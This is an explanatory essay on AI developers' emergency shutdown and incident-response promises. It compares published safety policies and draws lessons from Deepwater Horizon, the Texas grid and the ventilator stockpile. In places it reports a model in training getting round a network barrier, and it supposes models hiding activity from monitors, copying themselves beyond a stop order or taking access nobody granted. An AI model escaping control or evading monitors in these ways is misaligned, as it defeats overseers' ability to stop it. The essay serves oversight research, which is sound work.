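# Can rarely used AI emergency shutdown and incident-response promises be trusted, and does testing them help?

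## What have AI developers promised to do in an emergency?

An emergency capacity is a means of response that an organisation keeps ready for rare use, like a hospital's backup generator. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have two main ones. A shutdown capability is the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop an AI system, its users' access or its training run. An incident-response team detects, contains, investigates and reports serious events. Developers rarely need either, so outsiders have little evidence that they would work, or that a developer would use them if doing so were expensive.

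AI developers have made most of their emergency promises in their frontier safety policies, which are published rules on which dangers trigger which safeguards, including pauses. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day. Companies use various names for these policies, including "responsible scaling policy" and "preparedness framework". A trigger is the observation or threshold that should prompt the use of an emergency capacity. A promise is credible to the extent that an informed outsider should expect the developer to use the capacity in time and the capacity to work. Real emergencies provide some evidence about credibility, and drills, which are planned rehearsals of a response, can provide more. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a scenario without operating any real system. A live test operates the real mechanism on a running system. In a red-team exercise,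 a team plays the adversary and looks for weaknesses in a defence or a response.

### From rate limits to a halted training run

Shutting down an AI model can mean intervening at any of several points, and these interventions differ a good deal in what they stop and whom they hurt. A model in use is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which the developer copies onto many machines in data centres. Running the model on a request to produce an output is called inference. Customers reach the model through an app or through an API, which lets their own software send it requests.

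The mildest measure is throttling, which caps how many requests a user or a class of users may send in a given time. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists rate limits among the access conditions that can vary from one customer to another. A cap slows down an abuser who needs thousands of requests but does little against one who needs ten. The next step up is to disable a capability while the model keeps running. The developer might withdraw the model's internet access, its ability to use other software, or the option of fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's own data. Suspending accounts is more selective, since it cuts off only particular people. OpenAI provides for permanent bans and for checks to prevent banned users from opening new accounts in large numbers.

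If a new version of a model is faulty, the developer can return to an earlier one. This works only if the earlier model is still available, the developer has enough machines to run it, and customers' software still works with it. OpenAI requires procedures for reverting changes to its systems and applications, which is a related precaution but not a promise to withdraw a model.

Stopping inference comes closest to the popular idea of pulling the plug. The clearest public example is a system that OpenAI calls the Control Room. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on a safety statement that OpenAI published in November 2026, the system can halt model output in research workloads within 35 seconds of a stop order. OpenAI built it into the infrastructure that runs inference, so it does not depend on each research project writing its own shutdown mechanism. This is sensible,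 because some teams might forget to write one. However, the 35-second figure comes from OpenAI, applies to research workloads, and does not include the time between the first sign of trouble and the stop order.

Developers may also want to halt a training run in an emergency, because a model can do damage before it is released. In reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which the model tries things and receives rewards for success, it may run code and operate software tools for hours. Training adjusts the model's weights over a long period and saves copies at intervals, so a halt need not destroy the work already done. The main drawback is delay, with expensive hardware standing idle or doing something less useful. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reports a two-week pause in reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026, and IT之家 reports a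 second halt of eleven days in the autumn, after a model in training had got round a network barrier.

Developers can also decline to release a finished model. OpenAI confirmed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had done this with a model named GPT‑6.1 Astra. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had paused general release of its new advanced models. Withholding a model protects the public from that model, but it does nothing about a model customers already have or one that is misbehaving inside the company.

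### Models that nobody can recall

Each of these steps assumes that the developer controls the machines on which the model runs. But some developers publish a model's weights, and anyone who downloads them can run the model on rented or private hardware, alter it and pass it on. The developer then has no account to suspend and no server to switch off. It can take down the official download page, but the copies remain, and a corrected version reaches only users who choose to install it.

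The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* describes most misuse of AI in biology and computer security as relatively low-stakes, at least for models offered through an API, because the developer can withdraw those models once somebody clearly misuses them. This reasoning doesn't apply to models with downloadable weights, which the developer can't withdraw once people have downloaded them. The RAND report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) points out that people can also use and modify open models with little oversight, so the developer may never learn that something has gone wrong.

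Developers of open-weight models have to decide what is safe to release before they publish the weights, because they can't withdraw them afterward. OpenAI says that releasing weights can require a new safety assessment, in which its testers should fine-tune the model as an attacker would. Theft has the same effect as publication, since a developer can't shut down copies of the weights that someone else holds. Any assessment of shutdown promises should therefore also cover security against theft.

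### The wording of the promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each company promised to publish a safety policy with its own thresholds for severe risk. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below those thresholds. The second promise applies to building or releasing a model, not to shutting down one that is already running, so the press coverage that called it a "kill switch" was misleading.

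*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compares the twelve policies that existed by December 2025. Nine included conditions for halting deployment, and eight included conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's policies had conditions for halting deployment but not development, while Magic's and NVIDIA's had conditions for halting development but not deployment.

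Anthropic published the earliest of these policies in September 2023. Its central promise, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, was that Anthropic would pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. The company has since made its stance depend on what competitors do. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, also committed the company to "internal safety procedures for incident scenarios". This clause covered pausing as well as incidents, and it included exercises. Few other passages in the developers' policies come as close to promising an emergency capacity with both a procedure and a rehearsal.

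It is less clear whether outsiders can still rely on the promise of drills, because Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4 of which took effect on 8 July, describes the company's governance commitments as "similar to those in our previous RSP" and mentions neither incident procedures nor exercises. It is harder to hold a company to a general assurance of similarity than to an explicit promise of drills. The new components described in the introduction are safety roadmaps, whose goals Anthropic calls "not hard commitments", and reports on the risks of its models. In version 3.1, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause development whenever it thinks fit, even where the policy does not require it. Any company has that freedom, and although writing it down removes an excuse for inaction,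 it gives outsiders nothing to check.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), offers a broader assurance. He calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable and argues that AI can be built safely, but adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This assurance takes effect only if Anthropic's leaders change their minds, and outsiders could not tell whether they had.

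OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has more definite triggers. It sorts dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, computer security and AI self-improvement into two levels, High and Critical. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release. At the Critical level it needs them during development too, and OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. In computer security, a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, without human help.

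This commitment is firm by the standards of the field, but it has two weaknesses. The halt lasts until OpenAI has written the missing standard, so OpenAI controls when it ends. Another clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones, provided that the overall risk does not rise meaningfully, that OpenAI says so publicly and that it stays more protective than the competitor. OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical, the most dangerous class. By 18 August 2026 the company had preliminary evidence that its model Astra might be at that level in computer security, but Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was still in progress.

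The framework has a fast-track procedure for risks of severe harm that develop rapidly. OpenAI can ask its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee of company leaders, to process the relevant report urgently. The group's chair "should also coordinate with OpenAI Leadership for immediate reaction as needed". The procedure has no deadline and doesn't specify what the immediate reaction should be.

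OpenAI is unusually clear about who decides. The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designate makes the final decision and can do so without the group. A committee of the board can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. This arrangement helps in an emergency because one person can order a stop without waiting for a vote, though that person can also decline to order one. The group will "strive" to recommend steps that are as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, which is reasonable in ordinary times but may favour milder measures when a stronger one is needed.

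OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet the requirements of Californian and European law, describes an AI Safety Incident Response Plan. The process starts with a report of a possible incident from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press. Staff then decide whether the event counts as a safety incident, how severe it is and which internal teams need to know. Response teams look for the root cause, scope and impact, and act to contain the incident "if necessary". Afterwards OpenAI works on longer-term fixes and checks whether it must report the event to the authorities. The outline covers the right stages, but it does not specify response times, the severity at which the company would stop a model or how often the teams practise. The lack of a practice schedule matters because OpenAI listed "Deprioritize safety drills" among the changes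 in its 2025 revision of the *Preparedness Framework*.

The other large developers' promises to halt depend mostly on a model's capabilities. Meta writes, in a passage METR reproduces, that it "will stop development" if a model reaches the company's critical risk threshold and the risk cannot be mitigated. Google DeepMind ties its rules to "Critical Capability Levels", the minimum abilities a model would need to cause severe harm along a foreseeable path. Microsoft uses qualitative criteria to grade models as low, medium, high or critical, and argues that such criteria are more flexible while assessment methods are still new. METR credits all three with conditions for halting both deployment and development. xAI uses looser language, describing thresholds and procedures that it "may utilize". METR's count of halting conditions includes one entry based on version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy,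 which Anthropic replaced about two months later.

### How firm the promises are

The fullest attempt to grade these documents is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), from SaferAI, a non-profit that studies risk management. It scores the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria, with quotations and reasons for each score. The criteria are adapted from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance, and cover risk identification, analysis, treatment and governance. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8; the median was 18. A company that adopted the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

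Escalation rules determine who must tell whom about a problem and who may then order a stop. They relate most directly to risk governance, the dimension that includes decision-making. The median company scored 20 per cent on risk governance, while a company combining the best practices of all twelve would have scored 75 per cent, the widest gap in any dimension. This suggests that good rules for decisions and oversight are available but most companies have not adopted them, since naming the person who can order a shutdown requires no scientific advance. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors.

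Stelling and colleagues found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when they write about pausing, and often leave it unclear who has the final decision or a veto. This qualifies METR's more favourable count, because a policy can contain a condition for halting and still leave the halt to the company's discretion. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their grades measure written commitments, and that a company might have an excellent emergency plan it has never published, or a well-written policy that its staff ignore. The benchmark is also strict for a young industry. The scores predate both Anthropic's rewritten policy and OpenAI's document on incidents, so the ranking of individual companies may have shifted.

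In a July 2025 RAND study, Somani and colleagues examined a narrower danger, loss of control, in which human oversight fails to constrain an autonomous AI system, with potentially catastrophic results. They concluded that the companies' frameworks had no consistent approach to escalation and that no clear thresholds existed for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. They urged developers to write escalation protocols and hold regular exercises on them.

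The policies contain many thresholds, but nearly all of them describe what a model is able to do, which the developer establishes by testing the model, writing a report and having a committee review it. An emergency is something a system is doing, perhaps for the first time and in the middle of the night, such as an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) copying files to an outside server. The engineer on duty cannot tell from the model's capability class whether this event is bad enough to stop everything. OpenAI has since published three tiers for loss of control, which it defines as including the inability to shut a model down. These too describe capabilities, such as evading detection or working unsupervised for long periods, and OpenAI calls most of them exploratory. Its incident plan provides for grading the severity of events, but the public outline does not give the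 grades. On the published record, the gap that RAND identified is still largely open.

### Three conditions for a credible promise

An emergency response can fail at three points, and a credible promise has to hold at all three.

A person or monitoring system must first notice the danger. OpenAI stated in November 2026 that it monitors its frontier models in most settings inside and outside the company, including all internal uses in which a model operates tools. That leaves some settings unmonitored, and a monitor can flag only what it can recognise.

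Then someone with the authority to act must decide to act. A clear trigger makes this easier because people have already argued about whether to stop. If the trigger is vague, they have to argue about it during the emergency, when they know what a shutdown would cost the company but not yet whether the alarm is real.

Finally, the mechanism must work. The order has to reach every machine running the model, and each machine has to execute it. No such order exists for weights that have left the company.

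The probability that all three things happen is a product:

P(response succeeds) = P(danger noticed) × P(decision to act, given notice) × P(mechanism works, given the decision)

Suppose, for illustration, that the three factors are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.99. The promise then has about a 0.30 chance of working. Making the nearly perfect switch flawless would leave that chance at about 0.30, but raising the chance of a decision from 0.5 to 0.9 would lift it to 0.53. The factors are conditional because the same cause can reduce more than one of them. For example, a model that has learned to hide its activity from the monitors may also have copied itself somewhere the stop order does not reach.

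Noticing the danger, deciding to act and stopping the system must together take less time than the danger takes to cause irreversible harm. Somani and colleagues warn that containment may fail if an AI system gains significant control over resources before anyone detects the risk. A stop that takes effect 35 seconds after the order is fast enough for many purposes if the order comes within minutes, but its speed makes little difference if the order comes after a week.

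## Why do standby systems fail when they are finally needed?

A shutdown mechanism that worked when its builders tested it may not work three years later, even if nobody has touched it. Batteries lose their charge in storage and rubber seals harden. Software can fail too, because administrators change passwords, and the digital certificates that let one machine prove its identity to another expire on a fixed date. The engineer who wrote the emergency procedure takes another job, her successor has read it but never carried it out, and the contact list still has the first engineer's phone number.

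A plan can also go out of date while every part of it still works, because the thing it protects has changed. If a hospital adds a wing without buying a bigger generator, the old one still starts every time but can no longer power the whole hospital. Inspecting the generator won't reveal this problem.

People soon notice a fault in something they use every day, but they rarely notice one in standby equipment, because a broken emergency generator sits as silently in the basement as a working one. Such a fault, called a dormant failure, stays hidden until someone tests or needs the equipment. Engineers add backup parts to make a system more reliable, but these parts also make dormant failures easier to miss. If either of two pumps can do the job alone, one can be broken for years without anyone downstream noticing.

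Tests can find dormant failures, but only if they exercise the part that has failed. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2014) includes an example from a refinery in Texas City, where an explosion occurred in 2005. An alarm there should have sounded when the liquid in a drum rose too high and lifted a float. Technicians tested the alarm every six months, typically by pushing the float up with a metal rod. This method concealed a defect in the float that probably stopped the alarm from working on the day of the explosion. The manufacturer recommended raising the liquid instead.

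### The blowout preventer on Deepwater Horizon

On 20 April 2010, oil and gas from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The accident killed 11 people and seriously injured 17, and oil flowed into the sea for 87 days, according to WorkBoat's *Deepwater Horizon blowout preventer failed due to unrecognized pipe buckling, report says*. A blowout preventer, a large stack of valves and rams on the seabed, should have sealed the well. BP, which was in charge of the well, and Transocean, which ran the rig, both required two barriers against a blowout during various stages of the work. They accepted an open blowout preventer as one of the two, assuming that the crew or an automatic system would close it when necessary.

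The crew closed the blowout preventer too late. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board estimates from a computer simulation that oil and gas began entering the well at about 8:51 in the evening. The driller investigated an odd pressure reading at 9:31, and the crew started closing the preventer at about 9:43. One of its rams sealed the well at about 9:47, but gas was already above it and rising toward the rig, where the first explosions came two minutes later. A crew member then pressed the emergency disconnect button, apparently without effect.

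That left an automatic backup, the deadman, which was meant to act if the rig lost its electrical, communication and hydraulic links to the preventer. It would drive two blades together to cut the drillpipe and close off the well. Either of two control units, the blue pod and the yellow pod, could set it off. Each pod held two computers, and any one of the four should have been able to complete the job.

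In the blue pod, several wires were missing, broken or in the wrong place. The Board believes that the pod therefore behaved as if it had already lost contact with the rig, and drained its main battery while it waited for the hydraulic pressure to fail as well. In the yellow pod, somebody had wired a critical valve incorrectly. Two coils were supposed to pull the valve open, and either was strong enough alone, but the wiring error made their magnetic fields cancel out. The valve probably opened anyway because of a second fault. The battery for one computer was too weak to work in the cold at the seabed, so only one coil received power and there was no opposing field to cancel its pull.

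The deadman therefore probably fired, by luck, and still failed to seal the well. Pressure differences had bent the drillpipe to one side, where the blades could not cut all of it. They punctured the pipe instead, and oil began to flow again through a well that the other ram had closed minutes before. The Board calls this the most likely sequence but says it cannot rule out others. Earlier inquiries disagreed about whether the deadman had worked, and they didn't have all the test results that the Board used.

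BP and Transocean tested the preventer every week, but only the parts needed for daily drilling. The cutting blades could close at low pressure, for an empty well, or at high pressure, to cut pipe. US rules required weekly tests of the low-pressure function, but no tests of the high-pressure function that the deadman used, or of the deadman itself. In 2003, a study for the US offshore regulator warned that such systems had almost no self-diagnosis, and that the first sign of a fault would be "failure to operate when needed". That same year, Transocean's own risk assessment listed the failure of a component in the preventer as a hazard and judged the existing controls adequate.

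Poor maintenance allowed the wiring faults to persist, and existing tests could have caught both. Neither pod could have passed the manufacturer's factory procedure, which runs each of the four computers separately and cuts the power and the hydraulic supply first in one order and then in the other. Transocean had also told its crews in 2002 how to check a valve of this kind for wrong wiring after rebuilding it. The faulty valve had probably been rebuilt on the rig, but investigators found no record that anyone had done the check.

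The preventer also had a problem that inspection can't find. For most of the drilling at Macondo, the rig used pipe 6⅝ inches across. When the rig entered service in 2001, the manufacturer rated the blades as able to cut pipe of this size, but by the formula it published in 2007, they could not do so reliably. At least one senior supervisor knew about the limit, and Transocean had a workaround in which a stronger set of blades cut the pipe first. The crew could do this from the control panel, but nobody had programmed the deadman to do it. So for long stretches of the job, the automatic backup could not reliably cut the pipe running through it, even with sound wiring and batteries. The rig happened to be using narrower pipe on the day of the accident.

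After the accident, US rules required tests of the deadman as a whole. The Board objected in 2014 that a preventer with the same wiring faults could pass. The blades close even if only one of the four computers works, so the crew sees a successful test. Routine tests would not have revealed the danger from bent pipe either, because cutting pipe damages the blades and crews therefore test them on an empty well.

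### The generators that restart the Texas grid

After a total blackout, operators can't just switch a power grid back on, because most power stations need electricity to start. They rely on blackstart resources, which *Item A-3*, a presentation by the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes as mainly generators that can start without power from the grid. These generators provide the electricity to start other plants, and operators rebuild the grid from there. A grid can run for decades without needing them to restart it.

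Texas came close to needing its standby systems for restarting the grid during the severe cold of Winter Storm Uri in February 2021. The state's grid operator ordered 20,000 megawatts of rolling blackouts to prevent a collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. The grid never went completely dark, so nobody had to attempt a full restart.

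Many of the generators might not have been able to help. The *FERC NERC Blackstart Study Report* (2024) from Texas RE, which oversees the reliability of the Texas grid, says that 82 per cent of blackstart and next-start resources were unavailable during the storm. The news report *Texas power grid too reliant on natural gas* is more cautious, saying that 82 per cent of the 28 blackstart resources, which would be 23, had an outage or lost output at some point during the storm. They may not all have been out at the same time, and some may still have been running at reduced power, so the figure doesn't prove that a restart would have failed. But it's a poor record for equipment meant to work during a blackout.

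So many generators failed in the same storm that they must have had weaknesses in common. If each of the 28 had a one-in-ten chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of 23 or more failing together would be far below one in a trillion. One shared weakness was vulnerability to cold, which caused generators across the region to break down or fail to start. FERC's *Final Report February 2021 Freeze Underscores Winterization Recommendations* (2021) called for stronger rules on preparing for cold weather. Another was dependence on natural gas, the primary fuel for all 28. A gas shortage could disable generators that were in working order, and a total blackout could cause a shortage by cutting off electricity to the equipment that moves the gas.

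The fault here was mainly an untested dependency. Regulators had already examined the subject. Texas RE lists a joint review of restoration plans in January 2016 and a study of blackstart availability in May 2018. It is fairly safe to infer that a routine start-up test in mild weather would have missed the problem, because such a test shows only that the generator can start without the grid when it has gas and its pipes haven't frozen. To find the weakness the generators shared, somebody would have had to test them in severe cold, or at least trace where the gas came from and ask what would keep it flowing.

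The inquiry that followed was broader. Texas RE's *Blackstart and Next-Start Resource Availability Study in the Texas Interconnection* covers generator testing, switching between fuels, fuel delivery, fuel contracts and coordination between the gas and electricity industries, much of which lies outside the power station. Only nine companies took part, all volunteers, and those with the worst arrangements had little reason to come forward. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) extended the inquiry to most of the rest of the continent's grid in *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025).

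### The ventilators in the national stockpile

The US government keeps a Strategic National Stockpile of medicines and equipment for emergencies, including ventilators. ASPR's *SNS held Ventilator Maintenance*, an undated page from the agency that runs the stockpile, promises that a contractor services every ventilator once a year, twice as often as the manufacturer recommends. Each service includes a full check of the machine's functions and any necessary repairs, so on paper this was a better testing regime than the one on Deepwater Horizon.

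But the maintenance depended on a contract. *A Ventilator Stockpile, With One Hitch* (The New York Times, 2020) reported that a contract with Vyaire, a manufacturer that maintained some of the ventilators, ran out in late August 2019. The government chose another company, Agiliti, on 30 September. According to NS Medical Devices, a trade publication, the previous contractor protested within days, and the government ordered Agiliti to stop work and then terminated the contract to review the award. Agiliti won again, and a contract record published by ProPublica gives 24 January 2020 as the new agreement's start date. By then, maintenance had stopped for about five months and the coronavirus had reached the United States. "I don't know who was responsible or if anybody was responsible", Agiliti's chief executive told The New York Times about the gap.

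On 1 April 2020, with states asking for tens of thousands of ventilators, 2,109 of those in the stockpile, about one in nine, were unavailable. The government said these were in maintenance "as part of the normal process" and the other 16,600 were "serviced, recertified and operable", according to a CNN report carried by the television station KVIA. That description is hard to reconcile with a five-month halt, and a spokeswoman did not answer The New York Times' questions about what had happened to maintenance in that time.

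Some of the ventilators that did reach hospitals also had problems. California received 170 that it described as broken, though federal officials attributed such problems to external batteries. Other machines came out of storage with flat batteries or without oxygen hoses. A Vyaire executive said the machines his company was seeing weren't "truly or fundamentally broken", but had probably gone without maintenance.

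The lapse may not explain all the faults. A machine that missed its yearly service in September 2019 and was still waiting in April 2020 would have gone about 19 months without service, which is within the manufacturer's two-year cycle. Either some parts, such as batteries, need attention more often than that, or some of the faults were older than the lapse. The New York Times found that nobody knew whether any were. The lapse certainly left thousands of machines waiting for service when they were most needed. The existing test could probably have found a flat battery or a missing hose, but for five months nobody had a contract to run it.

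The ventilators were part of a wider failure. *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023), an audit by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that staff had distributed their supplies quite well but didn't have enough. They used a plan written for influenza and sent out about 90 per cent of the relevant supplies in three shipments between 11 and 24 March 2020. Congress had set up the stockpile largely for bioterrorism. Later laws and events widened its task to every kind of health emergency, but its funding did not keep pace. The last annual review of its contents dated from 2016. The government had also begun moving the stockpile between agencies in October 2018 and had not finished when the pandemic started.

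The government had even rehearsed for a pandemic. In August 2019, the month in which the maintenance contract lapsed, federal agencies and states held a four-day exercise called Crimson Contagion, which simulated an outbreak of bird flu. It showed that manufacturers would be unable to meet demand for supplies, that other countries would keep theirs, and that participants were unclear about which federal agency was responsible for what. The same problems arose in the COVID-19 pandemic. The agency circulated its report on the exercise in January 2020, when doctors were already reporting the first American cases, and the auditors concluded that there was too little time left to act on it. Planners had also assumed that doctors would recognise influenza by its symptoms, so they made no provision for diagnostic tests, which turned out to be vital against a virus that people without symptoms could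 spread.

### How an AI shutdown procedure could decay

None of these inquiries concerned AI, so applying their findings to an AI shutdown procedure is an inference. But an AI developer's computers, suppliers and customers change much faster than an oil rig does, which gives a shutdown procedure more chances to become outdated.

New data centres are the simplest case. A stop system such as OpenAI's Control Room can halt only the machines connected to it. Whenever a developer adds a data centre, its engineers have to connect the new machines to the stop system and keep the necessary credentials valid. If they are in a hurry and put this off, the models will still run normally. A stop order would then halt every machine on the system's list, and the engineers' screens could show complete success while machines missing from the list kept running. The same could happen if the company adopted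 new chips or new software for running models and the old stop command no longer worked on them.

A test of the whole system could miss this, as it could with the deadman. The developer would need to test each site separately and compare the stop system's list of machines with a record kept for a different purpose, such as the data centres' electricity bills. The stop order won't reach a machine that uses power but isn't on the list.

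Cloud partners resemble the ventilators more than the blowout preventer, because a shutdown depends partly on a contract when another company owns the machines or sells access to the model under its own name. The developer has to know who at the partner can accept a stop order at night, how that person will check that the order is genuine, and whether the partner may refuse. These arrangements can change when people change jobs or contracts are renewed. The risk is greatest during a change of supplier, when each side may assume that the other is responsible. An unannounced call to the partner's night staff would reveal several of these problems, all of which a test confined to the developer's own data centres would miss.

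AI agents create a different gap. An agent that works on outside services needs credentials for them, such as passwords or access tokens. Halting inference stops the agent from giving new instructions, but it doesn't cancel the ones already given. A program that the agent started on a rented server will keep running, a scheduled payment will still go out, and the credentials will still work for anyone who has a copy. To stop everything, the incident-response team would have to revoke each credential and shut down each outside process, which requires an up-to-date list of both. Such a list goes out of date at least as fast as a list of phone numbers. It may also be incomplete from the start if agents can obtain access that nobody gave them, which is a realistic worry because a model in training at OpenAI got round a network barrier in the autumn of 2026. A developer that tests its stop order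 only on agents confined to its own network won't learn whether it can stop outside processes.

Dependence on the model is the hardest of these changes to track, and it can begin inside the company. If the incident-response team uses the model to read logs and write repairs, or if the monitors run on the same machines as the model, a full shutdown also disables the tools needed to handle the emergency. Texas had a similar circular dependence, in which the generators meant to restart the grid needed gas and the gas supply needed electricity. The developer can find this kind of problem by running a drill in which its responders work with the model switched off.

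Customers have the same problem, and the developer is less likely to see it. A company that hands its customer service or accounts to a model may keep its old software and procedures as a fallback, but these decay like any other standby system. After two years, few employees may remember how to do the work by hand. The developer might also have written its shutdown procedure when the model was an experiment that it could stop without hurting anyone. If thousands of businesses now rely on the model, following the same procedure causes far more damage.

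## Why might a developer not use a shutdown that works?

A working shutdown system does nothing until someone with authority uses it. That person may hesitate if thousands of businesses depend on the model and the company loses money every hour it is off. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best one to announce beforehand but no longer the best one for its author to carry out when the time comes.

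Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the standard account in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of their examples is a flood plain where the government would prefer that nobody build houses. It could announce that it will never pay for dams there, and if people believed this, they would build elsewhere. But people know that once the houses are standing, the government will want to protect them. So they build, and the government pays for the dams. It makes the best available choice at each step, yet ends up worse off than if it had been unable to break its promise.

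Kydland and Prescott showed where the two calculations part. Let x₁ be what people do today, π₂ the policy the government follows tomorrow, and S the welfare of society. Seen from today, in simplified form, the effect of tomorrow's policy has two parts:

effect of π₂ on S = direct effect + (effect of x₁ on S) × (effect of π₂ on x₁)

The second part is how the expected policy affects what people do now. By tomorrow, people have already acted, so the government ignores that part and chooses a different policy.

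A developer can sincerely promise to shut down an AI system in an emergency and later have a financial reason not to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the promise earns the developer $1 billion in trust from customers and regulators, and that there is a 10 per cent chance of an emergency. In an emergency, shutting down would cost the company $3 billion. Carrying on would cost it an expected $2 billion in lawsuits and lost business, and would cost everyone else an expected $8 billion. Before any emergency, the company gains by making the promise and intending to keep it, because $1 billion in trust outweighs a 10 per cent chance of losing a net $1 billion, which is an expected loss of $100 million. Once an emergency happens, the company has already benefited from that trust and would save $1 billion by carrying on, even though the expected harm to others is far greater. It would still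 have a financial reason to shut down if breaking the promise destroyed more than $1 billion in future trust, but that can happen only if outsiders notice.

Thomas Schelling looked for ways out of such traps in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). He imagined a kidnapper who has lost his nerve and would free his victim if he could be sure the victim wouldn't go to the police. The victim promises silence, but both know he will have no reason to keep his word once he is free. Schelling's solution is for the victim to give the kidnapper something to blackmail him with. This is a commitment device, an arrangement that penalizes people for breaking a promise or prevents them from breaking it. Bonds, insurance and legal penalties could do the same for an AI developer.

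### What outsiders can learn from a capacity nobody uses

Without such a device, outsiders have to judge from the developer's behaviour. Bayes' rule shows how far each observation should move them. Suppose they start out thinking it 50 per cent likely that a developer is committed to its promise. A committed developer would let an emergency pass without using its shutdown capability only 10 per cent of the time, perhaps because its monitors missed the danger. An uncommitted one would do so 70 per cent of the time. If an emergency passes and the developer does nothing, then

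P(committed | not used) = (0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125

and belief falls from 50 to 12.5 per cent. The table applies the same rule to other observations, again with invented probabilities.

| What outsiders observe | Probability if committed | Probability if uncommitted | Belief afterwards, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, capacity not used | 0.10 | 0.70 | 12.5% |
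| Emergency, capacity used | 0.90 | 0.30 | 75% |
| Stop that costs the developer little | 0.90 | 0.80 | 53% |
| Year known to have had no emergency | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| Quiet year with a 20% chance of a hidden emergency | 0.82 | 0.94 | 47% |

On these numbers, trust is easier to lose than to regain. If a developer missed one emergency and used its shutdown in the next, belief in its commitment would recover only to 30 per cent. It would need to use the shutdown in two emergencies to bring belief above 50 per cent. A shutdown that does the developer little harm is weak evidence of commitment, since an uncommitted developer would probably have carried it out too.

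If outsiders know that a year passed without an emergency, that year gives them no evidence about whether the developer would shut down in one. But if the developer could have hidden an emergency and could not have hidden a shutdown, each quiet year counts slightly against it. Ten years like the one in the last row would lower outsiders' belief that it would shut down to about 20 per cent. An honest developer therefore has a reason to disclose its close calls, because otherwise outsiders have to allow for ones they never hear about.

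### Battlegroups, a bank and a bond programme

The European Union has kept military units called battlegroups on call since January 2007. Each has about 1,500 soldiers, stands by for six months and should be able to reach a crisis within ten days of a decision. The EU had never sent one into action by 2025, when it made them part of a larger Rapid Deployment Capacity, although it had had occasions to. In late 2008 the United Nations asked for European troops to help protect civilians in eastern Congo, and European governments declined to send a battlegroup. In 2014 they sent soldiers to the Central African Republic, but as a separate force that took months to assemble.

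The decision rules explain much of this record. All member states must agree to a deployment, and the countries that send soldiers pay most of the bill. The governments on call when a crisis comes therefore have the strongest reason to object, and no government faces a penalty if the soldiers stay at home.

After the 2008 financial crisis, Swiss regulators required the largest banks to have resolution plans, which set out how the authorities would handle a failing bank without a taxpayer rescue. Under the plan for Credit Suisse, bondholders would have absorbed the losses while the bank's essential services kept running. But when the bank neared collapse in March 2023, the authorities instead arranged a takeover by its rival UBS, supported by public guarantees and emergency lending. The finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, said that using the plan would probably have set off an international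 financial crisis. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, later concluded that the plan had been a workable alternative.

Nobody can settle that disagreement, because nobody tried the plan. The officials may well have been right, because markets were already nervous after Silicon Valley Bank failed nine days earlier. But banks tend to fail when markets are nervous, so a plan that is too dangerous to use then is of little use. Investors in other large banks had reason to doubt those banks' plans too.

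The European Central Bank made a promise that held up much better. In the summer of 2012, investors were selling Spanish and Italian government bonds, partly because they feared the euro would break up, and their selling made a break-up more likely. In July the bank's president, Mario Draghi, promised to do "whatever it takes" to preserve the currency. In September the bank announced Outright Monetary Transactions, a programme to buy troubled countries' bonds, with no limit set in advance, if those countries accepted conditions on their economic policy. Spain's ten-year borrowing cost fell from above 7 per cent in July to below 6 by the end of the year, although the bank has never bought a bond under the programme.

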